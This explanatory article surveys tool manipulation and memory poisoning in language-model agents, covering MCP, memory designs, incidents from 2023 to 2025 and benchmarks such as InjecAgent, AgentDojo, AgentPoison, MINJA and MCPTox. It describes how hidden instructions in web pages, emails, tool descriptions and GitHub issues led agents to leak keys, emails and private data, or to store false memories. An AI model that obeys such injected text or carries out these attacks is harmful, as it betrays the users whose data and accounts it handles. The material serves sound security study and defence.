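# Tool Manipulation and Memory Poisoning in Language-Model Agents

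## How agents use tools and memory

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on what they return. The tools might search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or make payments. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. Both tools and notes add text to the model's input that the user didn't write and often never sees. An outsider who controls some of this text can change what the agent does. In tool manipulation, the hostile text is in a tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool is for, or in the results it returns. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets false or hostile content into the agent's stored notes, where it can affect sessions weeks later. Researchers demonstrated the first attacks on chatbot plug-ins in 2023.

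### One session, step by step

The host application is the program around the model. It connects the tools, assembles the model's input and shows the user what happens. *MemLineage* (2026), a design for tracking the origins of memory entries, similarly defines an agent as a host process that drives a chat model in a loop, calling tools and consulting memory between turns.

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks such an agent to send a client the May invoice. The session runs roughly as follows.

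1. The host application collects the descriptions of the available tools. Each description tells the model what a tool does, when to use it and what inputs it takes.
2. The host application adds its own standing instructions (the system prompt), the owner's request, and any stored memories that seem relevant, such as a note that this client wants invoices as PDF files.
3. The model processes all of this text and produces more text. The output may be an answer. It may also be a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs, for example a search of the address book for this client.
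4. The host application carries out the call, in some products only after the owner approves it, and appends the result to the earlier text. The model then runs again on the longer text. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model produces a final answer.
5. During the work or at its end, the host application or the model may save something for later sessions.

The context window is the text available to the model at any one step. The term also refers to the size limit on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Every tool result lengthens the input, and OpenAI notes that an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a single turn can use up the limit. The agent then has to drop some of the text, and it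 loses anything it drops without saving. Developers add memory systems for this reason and because a new session starts with an empty window.

### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The owner's agent needs an address book, a mailbox and an accounting program, which may come from three different companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, gives such tools a common way to connect. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, and it may run on the user's own machine or on a supplier's computers.

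The project's overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes the exchange. The host application opens a separate connection to each server and requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and schema of permitted inputs. The host then merges the tools from all servers into a single registry for the model. When the model produces a tool call, the host intercepts it, routes it to the right server and puts the result back into the conversation. A server can also notify the host that its tools have changed, and the host then typically fetches the new list, even mid-conversation.

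MCP standardises how messages are exchanged, but each application's developers decide how to use the model and how to manage the text it receives. Persistent memory, which is information that an agent stores outside the model and retrieves in later sessions, is therefore mostly the host application's responsibility. The July 2026 version of MCP removed the protocol's own sessions, so each request is now self-contained. The Agentic AI Foundation counts this among the most important changes in that version.

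The standard separates servers from one another. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host application keeps the full history, but it also combines the context from all its connections. The separation therefore limits what a server can learn but does little to limit what its text can influence once that text reaches the model. For example, the descriptions of a weather server and a mail server can sit a few lines apart in the same context window, even if the two servers never exchange a message.

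*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that a server's tool descriptions enter the context window when the host application connects, before anyone has called a tool, and that a hostile server can use the model to reach tools on other servers. Host applications with many servers can instead load descriptions progressively, as a task requires them. This reduces the amount of text in the window at one time, but the loaded descriptions still share that window.

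Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that host applications show users which tools the model can reach and ask them to confirm operations, and that a human always be able to refuse a call. It does not prescribe a particular user interface. It requires client software to treat annotations, the optional notes on how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Deciding which servers deserve trust is harder, and users often do it with a single click at installation.

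### What agents remember

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, the paper that introduced the memory-poisoning benchmark MPBench, divide long-term memory into three types:

- **Facts** are statements about the user or the world, such as "this client pays in euros".
- **Experiences** are records of past actions and their outcomes. An agent might note that an upload to the client's portal failed and that email worked.
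- **Procedures** are reusable sets of steps, for instance how to export, check and send an invoice.

Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most damaging place for false content. Procedures directly govern what the agent does, rather than informing the model's reasoning as facts do. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) instead uses terms from psychology for its categories, dividing memory into semantic, episodic and procedural. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, distinguish factual and experiential memory from working memory, which holds material for the current task.

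The formal picture is simple. Dash and colleagues write a memory system as *M* = (*S*, *W*, *R*). *S* is the store. *W* is the write function, which takes the current context and produces an update to the store. *R* is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some subset of the stored entries. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that follows planted content over many sessions, add time to this picture:

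*cₜ* = *ρ*(*Mₜ₋₁*, *xₜ*)

*Mₜ* = *U*(*Mₜ₋₁*, *τₜ*)

*M* is the state of the memory. Before session *t*, the retrieval function *ρ* takes the memory left by the previous session and the user's new request *xₜ*, and returns the entries *cₜ* that the model will see with that request. After the session, the write function *U* updates the memory from *τₜ*, the complete record of the request, the tool calls, their results and the final response. The tool results matter most because they may contain text written by strangers, which *U* can store in the memory and *ρ* can return to the model in a later session.

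Agents rarely copy text into memory unchanged. Hu and colleagues divide the writing process into formation, which extracts what might be useful later, and evolution, which merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards entries of little value. A stored entry may therefore look very different from its source text, and it may not record where it came from.

Agents also differ in how they retrieve memory. Of the two that Dash and colleagues studied, HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the model calls a memory-search tool. A false note can therefore affect HERMES from the first step, but OpenClaw only after a search returns it.

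### Instructions and data in one sequence

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats an attacker's text as instructions. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a study of MCP servers, distinguishes two forms by how the text reaches the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in outside content, such as a web page, a document or a tool's response, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Tool manipulation is usually indirect, and much memory poisoning begins with indirect injection.

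The problem stems from how models receive text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparing prompt injection with an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database never executes the field's contents. Language models have no equivalent separation. A model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, whether the earlier tokens came from the user, a tool description or a stranger's email.

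David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary programs with this flaw can be repaired, but David C argues that designers using language models should assume some risk will remain and restrict what a deceived system can do.

Host applications label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give these sources different authority. The labels help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that neither labels nor written warnings create a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer the source of a text more from how it sounds than from its label.

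A model won't necessarily obey every instruction an attacker plants. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes between an injection being present in the input and succeeding, which requires the model to follow it in place of the user's task. Memory complicates this distinction because the model may take no harmful action when it first reads the text but still save the content for later.

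### The forwarded invoices

Yang and colleagues give an example that fits the firm described above. The owner asks the agent to go through the day's mail. One email, from a stranger, falsely says that the owner wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address.

If an agent has no memory, it may forward an invoice to the stranger when the model treats the email as trustworthy and the session also involves sending that invoice. The context window is lost when the session ends, so the stranger has to get another email in front of the agent to steal another invoice.

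If the agent has memory, the email becomes part of the session record that the write function processes. The function may store an entry such as "The owner wants invoices forwarded to this address." Unless the system records where entries come from, this one looks the same as a preference the owner actually expressed. A month later, the owner asks the agent to invoice a different client. The retrieval function returns the entry because it concerns invoices, the host application places it beside the request, and the model follows it. The same can happen with every later invoice. By then the email is no longer in the context window, and deleting it from the mailbox would not remove the entry from memory.

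The attack can fail at several points. The memory system may not save the statement, a later search may not retrieve it, or the model may request confirmation from the owner before sending anything to an unfamiliar address. An experiment that reports only one of these outcomes doesn't show how dangerous the attack is overall.

### Levels of attacker access

The stranger in this example can only write an email. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) defines such an attacker as someone who cannot see or alter the model, the system prompt, the memory store or the mechanisms that write to and read from it, and who takes no part in the later sessions. The attacker can influence the assistant only through a document, web page or message that the user brings to it.

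An ordinary user of a shared agent can poison the memory that other users rely on. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied a hospital-records agent with a single memory for all staff. Their attacker has an ordinary login and no special rights, and cannot edit the memory directly. But by sending many messages, the attacker can induce the agent to store a false record that a colleague's request will later retrieve. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a defence design, addresses this case by treating each user's statements as authoritative only for that user.

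Someone who runs a tool server writes the tool descriptions the model reads and every result the tools return, and can change both later. However, a user or administrator must first connect the server. Direct access to the memory store gives an attacker more power, because they can add an entry without persuading the agent to write it. Sunil and colleagues classify AgentPoison, an earlier attack, as one that relies on this direct access.

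Success rates at one of these levels are weak evidence about another. An experiment with direct access skips the write step, so it can show how often an agent retrieves and obeys planted entries, but not whether it would have saved the same content from an email. Results for shared agents depend on conditions that a personal assistant may lack. The attacker's messages arrive through the user channel, which the model is supposed to obey, and the harm spreads only because other people use the same memory. Dash and colleagues exclude both shared memory and direct access from their study because they consider them stronger threats than the one they measure.

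*MemSecBench* (2026) measures what happens after hostile content has reached the agent, either in a workspace file or as a direct instruction. It does not examine how an attacker would gain access to the account or session. Estimating how often a real attacker would succeed therefore requires combining its rates with data on how often delivery works.

Even when the attacker's access stays the same, an attack's success can depend greatly on what is already in the agent's memory. Sunil and colleagues tried to make the hospital agent return data for the wrong patient. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but only 6.67% of the time when it already held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient in question. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate fell from 52.94% to zero, although the measured injection success rate stayed close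 to 100%.

The experiment was small, with one pair of patients and one target question, and the agent retrieved at most three records by crudely comparing spelling. Still, it gives reason to distrust rates from agents that start with an empty memory. In the hospital, correct records about the same patient competed with the false ones for the three places and gave the model a pattern to follow. The owner of the small firm may not have the same protection, because an owner who has never told the agent anything about forwarding invoices has no correct record to compete with the stranger's note.

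## Early attacks on plug-ins and memory stores, 2023 to early 2025

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker can be someone other than the person typing into the model. Early research on prompt injection had assumed they were the same person.

They tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. They hid instructions in a page's code, where a reader wouldn't see them, and the chatbot followed them. In one session, a researcher played a journalist. The chatbot asked for the journalist's name and about their work, then urged them to follow a link with the name encoded in it. The hidden text set only the goal and left the method of persuasion to the model. Bing Chat ended conversations when users typed known jailbreak prompts,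 but not when similar text appeared in a web page.

Greshake and colleagues also built a mock chat application on GPT-4, with tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory. One hostile email made the model forward the email's instructions to the user's contacts. In another test, which resembled later memory-poisoning attacks, the model saved part of the injected text in its memory. It behaved normally after a reset, but when the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, it began following the injected instructions again. The instructions only made it talk like a pirate, but the test showed that an injection could outlast the session it arrived in.

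These demonstrations did not measure how often the attacks worked. Injections against GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, depended heavily on the surrounding code and were much less effective in larger programs.

### The plug-in demonstrations

Researchers soon had a live product to test in ChatGPT's plug-ins, an early way of connecting the chatbot to other companies' services. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, added instructions to the transcript of a YouTube video on Rehberger's own channel and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT followed them, telling a joke and calling itself a genie (Tom's Hardware, *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*). In *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison called this the first example of indirect prompt injection against a ChatGPT plug-in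 they had seen in the wild.

The next demonstration, also in May 2023, extracted private data. In Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a user asks ChatGPT to visit a web page through WebPilot, a browsing plug-in. Text on the page directs ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through a second plug-in, Zapier, and summarise it. ChatGPT then sends the summary to the attacker by loading a web address that contains it. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, described this as the first working proof of concept they had seen that took private data through plug-ins.

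A journalist reproduced the underlying behaviour with a copy of a news article. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then started searching for flights from Seattle to Hawaii without being asked.

Earlier demonstrations had been mostly jokes, by Rehberger's own account. This one showed that an attacker could use a powerful plug-in through a harmless one. WebPilot fetched a page, as it was meant to, and Zapier answered a request from a program the user had authorised, so checking each plug-in separately would not have revealed the problem. Rehberger recommended preventing plug-ins from triggering one another by default and showing users what data each one receives. Zapier added a confirmation step that required the user to authenticate, because injected text could otherwise direct ChatGPT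 to confirm the action itself. In these attacks the hostile text came from a web page or a video. Tool poisoning, which puts the hostile text in the tool's own description, followed in April 2025.

### The first benchmarks

By 2024 researchers had begun to measure how often agents obey such text. In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a doctor, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment. The test assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, gives the model a simulated response containing the attacker's instruction, and checks what the model does next.

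A prompted agent based on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of valid cases, and in 47% when a stock phrase reinforced the instruction. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for tool use did so in about 7% of cases, with or without the phrase. When attacks that aimed to steal data from the prompted agent failed, it was usually because the agent did not retrieve the data. Once it had retrieved the data, it sent it to the attacker 97.7% of the time.

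*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on complete tasks in working simulations of an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary program code to check outcomes, such as whether money has left the account, because an injection might also deceive a language model acting as the judge.

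Attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for injections. They rarely succeeded when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even after an injection had misled them. A low attack success rate could therefore reflect a model's limited ability rather than its resistance to injections.

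AgentDojo has remained in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of user and attacker tasks.

Neither benchmark could detect attacks that work through an agent's memory. Each AgentDojo case ends after one user task, and the agent carries over no notes from earlier tasks. If an agent with memory ignored an injected sentence but saved it, such a test would record a failed attack, even if the agent acted on the sentence a week later. MemoryDojo measures these later effects. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot alter later requests or tool results, so planted text can affect later sessions only through what the agent has stored.

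### Memory in ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI introduced a memory feature in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May 2024, Embrace the Red's post *ChatGPT* examined three ways outsiders could plant memories: connected apps, uploaded documents or images, and web browsing. The memory feature was on by default. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

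Rehberger followed up in June with an attack that stole data. In Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a user of the macOS app opens a hostile web page, which causes ChatGPT to save instructions as a memory. In every later conversation, these instructions make the app request an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies in the image's address.

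Rehberger had already reported the image technique to OpenAI in April 2023. In December 2023 OpenAI added a check on image addresses, but only in the web version of ChatGPT, and the macOS app later shipped with the same weakness. Before ChatGPT had memory, an attacker could use the technique only in the conversation that contained the injection, but with memory, one visit to a hostile page was enough to expose all later conversations.

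OpenAI's September 2024 fix stopped the macOS app from sending data out through images, but a web page or document could still cause ChatGPT to save a memory. Rehberger advised users to review their stored memories regularly. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, which the security firm began reporting to OpenAI in December 2024, found that web browsing could still plant memories even though ChatGPT used a separate model to read pages. In January 2026, Radware's *ZombieAgent* reported that a shared file could also plant memories.

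Unlike ChatGPT in these tests, Google's Gemini generally did not call sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while processing untrusted content. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, from February 2025, shows how a document can get around this safeguard by delaying the save until the user's next reply. Gemini treated the reply as the user's request to save and stored false personal details, including an age of 102.

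Rehberger had reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, and the delaying technique more than a year before that. Google rated the likelihood and impact as low and had not fixed the problem when the post appeared. It had earlier restricted how Gemini displayed links, which blocked a known way of stealing data, but according to Techzine it took no further steps against the underlying weakness.

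The low rating had some basis, because the attack worked only if the user opened a hostile document, continued the conversation and overlooked a visible notice that Gemini had saved something. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant, and recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before saving. The harm from a false memory also depends on what the assistant can do with it. A chatbot that stores the wrong age for its user is a nuisance, but an agent that sends invoices could cost its owner money if its memory contains the wrong payment address.

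### AgentPoison and access to the store

Rehberger's demonstrations showed that outsiders could write to memory, but gave no success rates. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, measured what happens once hostile records are in the store. The attacker inserts a few records that link a short piece of text, called a trigger, to a harmful action. When a user's request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves these records as examples of past work and tends to imitate them. Requests without the trigger work almost as well as before. Security researchers call this kind of hidden, triggered behavior a backdoor. Previous backdoor attacks on agents had tampered with the model's training data, but AgentPoison required no training.

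Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a hospital-records agent. They added 20 poisoned experiences to the driving agent's store of about 23,000. On average across all the tests, the agent retrieved only poisoned records in 81.2% of triggered requests, and the attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6%. The success rate of more than 80% given in the abstract is for retrieval, but the lower figure is more relevant to assessing the danger.

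Both figures depend on the strong assumptions that the attacker can add records to the store and can inspect the retrieval model, the component that finds entries similar to a request. Chen and colleagues defend the first assumption by pointing to agents that rely on outside retrieval services or on sources anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. They also found that triggers designed for one retrieval model often worked on others. But the trigger still has to appear in the victim's request, which an outsider usually can't control.

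The hospital agent normally starts with four records in memory, and with so few, almost every attack Chen and colleagues tried succeeded. They added 700 records to make the test harder.

### MINJA and shared memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that removed the need for direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared by all users. The attacker asks normal-looking questions that include a false claim, such as that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent uses the claim in its reasoning and saves the exchange. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve the exchange as an example and look up the wrong person.

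On average, the attack made the agent produce the planted reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and then affected 76.8% of the victims' questions. Later work often cites slightly lower figures, over 95% and about 70%. Success against victims varied widely. It was 57% for swapped patient numbers and 98.9% for a shopping agent based on GPT-4o. The hospital agent saves every exchange, so its figure for the attacker's questions measures whether the saved record contains the false reasoning.

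MINJA suggested that any user could poison an agent's memory, provided that users share that memory. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common, and that an attacker might hijack another user's account where memories are separate. But hijacking an account is a much harder first step than asking the agent a question.

They also tried using GPT-4o to detect the attacker's questions. With an instruction written for the hospital agent, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attacks on patient records but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. With a general instruction to look for risk, it caught 53 of the shopping attacks. On patient records, it caught 123 attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

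### The re-examination of MINJA

In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues tested whether MINJA would work as well in a system already in use. They tried 50 versions of the false claim on the hospital agent described earlier. Six legitimate records were enough to make the attack fail almost every time. The Llama comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers cleared the memory between attacks in the first condition but let it accumulate in the second.

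Doubling the attacker's messages from two to four made no significant difference. Increasing the number of records that the agent retrieved for each question did:

| Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

With ten places instead of three, the false records reached the model alongside the legitimate ones. Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system, with far more records, would be very hard to poison this way.

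The original experiments only partly support that conclusion. Dong and colleagues had mixed the attacker's questions with harmless ones, so the agents' memories weren't empty, but none of the harmless questions concerned the victim. When they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on a second set of hospital records and above 95% on the shopping agent. Protection seems to depend on whether the correct records resemble the victim's question more closely than the false ones do, so a larger memory isn't enough by itself.

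The two studies also differ in ways that make their rates hard to compare. Dong and colleagues sent 15 attack questions for each pair of patients, used GPT-4 for the hospital agent and retrieved records by similarity of meaning. Sunil and colleagues sent two or four, used smaller models and retrieved records by similarity of spelling.

Sunil and colleagues then tested a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the agent stored nothing. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score, and 54 of the accepted memories were attacks.

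Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, consider the attackers in AgentPoison and MINJA unrealistic, because AgentPoison's can write to the memory store and MINJA's can talk to the agent. The objection to MINJA is persuasive for a personal assistant, where talking to the agent would require the owner's login, but weaker for a hospital system with many legitimate users. Their own attacker can only send messages, such as emails, to the agent's owner. Across five agent designs, about 98% of these attempts put the planted content into memory, and in about 60% on average, the agent retrieved the content and it influenced what the agent did.

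## Manipulated tool descriptions and tool results, from April 2025

On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for agents, showed in its *MCP Security Notification* that an attacker could put hostile text in a tool's description instead of in a page or video the tool fetches. The notification described three attacks on agents that use MCP: tool poisoning, rug pulls and shadowing. All three depend on the difference between what the model reads and what the user sees.

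### Tool poisoning, rug pulls and shadowing

In tool poisoning, the attacker publishes an MCP server with a tool that looks useful. When a user connects to the server, it sends the host application a description that explains the tool but also contains instructions for the model. The model reads the whole description, while the user typically sees only a name or a short summary. When the user later makes an ordinary request, the model follows the hidden instructions as though they were part of using the tool correctly.

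In a rug pull, a server provides a tool with a harmless description and changes the description after the user approves the tool, so careful review at installation gives no protection. The tool keeps the same name, and the model reads the new description the next time the host application fetches the list of tools. The user sees no change unless the host application checks the new description against the old one and asks for approval again. Invariant Labs compared this to a known problem with the Python Package Index, a public library of software, where attackers have uploaded packages and modified them later.

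Shadowing requires at least two servers. Suppose a trusted server sends an accurate description of an email tool. The attacker's server sends a description of a different tool but adds instructions for using the email tool. Because both descriptions are in the same context window, the model may follow the attacker's instructions when it uses the email tool. The user sees only a call to a tool they already trust.

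Invariant Labs demonstrated two of these attacks on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the first, they connected Cursor to a server offering a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's poisoned description contained instructions to read two private files and include their contents in the tool call. The files were the user's MCP settings, which often contain credentials for other servers, and an SSH key, which can give access to remote computers. When the user asked the agent to add two numbers, it read both files and sent their contents to the attacker's server.

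The second experiment used a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with another tool for adding numbers. The user asked the agent to email a particular person. The agent sent the email to the attacker's address instead, and the change appeared only in the inputs of the tool call. The adding tool's description was enough to redirect the email, even though the agent had no reason to use that tool.

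Invariant Labs pointed out that an attacker could combine a rug pull with shadowing, and that the malicious server might then never appear in the record of actions shown to the user. Both experiments were demonstrations, without a count of how often the agent obeyed.

### Why approval did not help

In the first experiment, Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified tool name, and even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the SSH key. The user could approve adding two numbers without seeing what else the agent was about to send.

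A dialog that displayed every input in full would have revealed the key, and an attentive user might have noticed the wrong address in the email experiment. But the user would have been checking the result of the manipulation one call at a time, with no indication of its source. In the email experiment, the call went to a tool and server the user trusted. A confirmation step applies only to calls, and the hostile description had entered the context window before the agent made any.

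Trail of Bits called the same weakness "line jumping" and demonstrated it with a tool description that made the model add a step to every command it proposed for the user's computer. The step would have given anyone with an account on the machine read and write access to the user's home folder. The host applications Trail of Bits tested, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, followed the description when working with other tools.

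Trail of Bits gave two reasons not to rely on the user as the final check against harmful commands. Many code editors let users turn off confirmation for commands, so a harmful command can run without the user approving it. People also tend to ask an assistant about things they don't know well, which makes them poor judges of whether a command contains something it shouldn't. For example, a developer who has to ask how to list the installed packages is unlikely to question an extra prefix on the command.

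Invariant Labs recommended making tool descriptions visible to users, separating servers more strictly and pinning tools. Pinning ties the user's approval to one exact version of a tool's description.

### Hostile text from an honest tool

Eight weeks later, Invariant Labs showed that an agent could leak private data even when every tool and description was genuine. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub projects can be public or private, and anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an "issue".

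The researchers set up a user with one public project, a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. Acting as the attacker, they wrote instructions for an agent in an issue on the public project. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent fetched them through GitHub's server and followed the attacker's instructions. It looked through the private projects and published what it found in a proposed change to the public one, where the attacker could read it. The leaked information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

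Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs noted that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching them.

The attack resembles the 2023 theft of email through two ChatGPT plug-ins, except that a single server supplied both the attacker's text and the access to private data. Invariant Labs said GitHub could not fix this by changing its server, because the server had correctly returned the text of an issue. Among other measures, Invariant Labs suggested limiting agents to one project per session.

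To poison a tool description, an attacker has to run or take over a server that the user connects to. Posting on a public page can be enough to plant text in a tool's results. However, the model usually reads a poisoned description whatever the user asks for, while it sees a GitHub issue only if the agent fetches it. Pinning can expose a rug pull, but it would not have flagged a problem with GitHub's server, because no description had changed.

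### MCPTox

The demonstrations did not show how often agents obey a poisoned description. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the first large test of this, *MCPTox*, using 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers. For each case, they placed one poisoned description beside the server's genuine tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded its tool calls. They wrote the cases with the help of language models, then checked by hand that one of the genuine tools could carry out the harmful action.

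The number of cases is uncertain. It is 1,312 in the first preprint and 1,348 in the version that Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) published at the AAAI conference, but the full paper's breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497 (224, 548 and 725). The success rates are calculated only from valid outputs, so any one rate may be based on fewer cases than any of these totals.

Wang and colleagues tested 20 agent settings, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. The attack succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average, and most often against OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%), Microsoft's Phi-4 (70.2%) and GPT-4o-mini (61.8%).

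The most effective attacks changed one input of a call that the user had wanted anyway, as in the Cursor email experiment, and succeeded in 46.7% of attempts. In other attacks, the user asked for what the attacker's tool appeared to offer, such as the current time, and the tool's description contained instructions to do something harmful with a different tool. These succeeded in 36.7% of attempts. Descriptions that set a false rule for some unrelated task, such as creating a file, succeeded in 26.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed input is harder for a model to detect because the agent still calls the tool that the user's request requires.

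Models almost never recognised the attack and refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. In most failed attacks, the agent did what the user had asked and didn't act on the hostile text. In another 18.9% of failed attacks, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these as failures because they defined success as getting a genuine tool to do the harm, which is less conspicuous. But the description had still influenced the agent, so the average success rate of 36.5% understates how often models were misled. It may overstate actual harm, because a recorded tool call doesn't show that the call would have run and done damage.

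Wang and colleagues also took attack texts from InjecAgent, which were written to appear in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. The researchers think position explains part of the gap, because a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, while a description is one entry in a long list. A model's resistance to hostile results is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to hostile descriptions.

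MCPTox covers only single requests. Its attacks were also fixed in advance, so the rates don't measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to a particular model.

### Are more capable models easier to deceive?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from the Qwen3 family, where turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the success rate from 14% to 41.8%, and the larger Qwen3-32B was more susceptible than the 8B version. The pattern is much less clear across companies, since the three models with the highest rates given above, o1-mini, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini, were all small for their time.

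Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, made a similar claim, which they called the "Paradox of Capability". Their benchmark, MCP-TDP, has 32 cases, each run in an isolated environment. The researchers inspected the files and logs afterwards to see whether the harmful action had happened. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The agents usually completed the user's task as well, so the user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

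According to Liu and colleagues, weaker models sometimes escaped harm because they couldn't carry out the attacker's more complicated instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues had seen the same thing in AgentDojo. This plausibly explains the lower end of the range, but MCP-TDP covers only eight models, all with rates of at least 72%, so it can't show much about capability in general. Some of its figures are also hard to explain. Each model had 160 runs, so a single failure would lower its overall rate to 99.4%, yet the paper reports several rates of 99.8%.

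MCP-TDP reports one result relevant to rug pulls. Attacks succeeded in 95.2% of cases when the poisoned description belonged to a familiar, existing tool, and in 82.8% when it belonged to a newly added one. Liu and colleagues believe that agents, like people, examine familiar tools less closely. But the hostile instructions were also worded differently, as maintenance in one condition and as a requirement of the tool in the other, which might explain the gap.

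In some runs with DeepSeek and Claude models, the agent carried out the hostile instruction, noticed that the outcome conflicted with the user's goal and tried to reverse it, for example by restoring a deleted file. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Trying to reverse the action wouldn't help against data theft, since an agent can't take back a file it has already sent.

Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the capability claim statistically in *MCP-SafetyBench*. Their benchmark, published at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, has 245 cases on real MCP servers. Each case pairs a multi-step task, such as analysing a company's finances, with one of 20 types of attack. The attacks succeeded in 29.8% of cases against Qwen3-235B, the most resistant of the 13 models, and in 48.2% against o4-mini, the least resistant.

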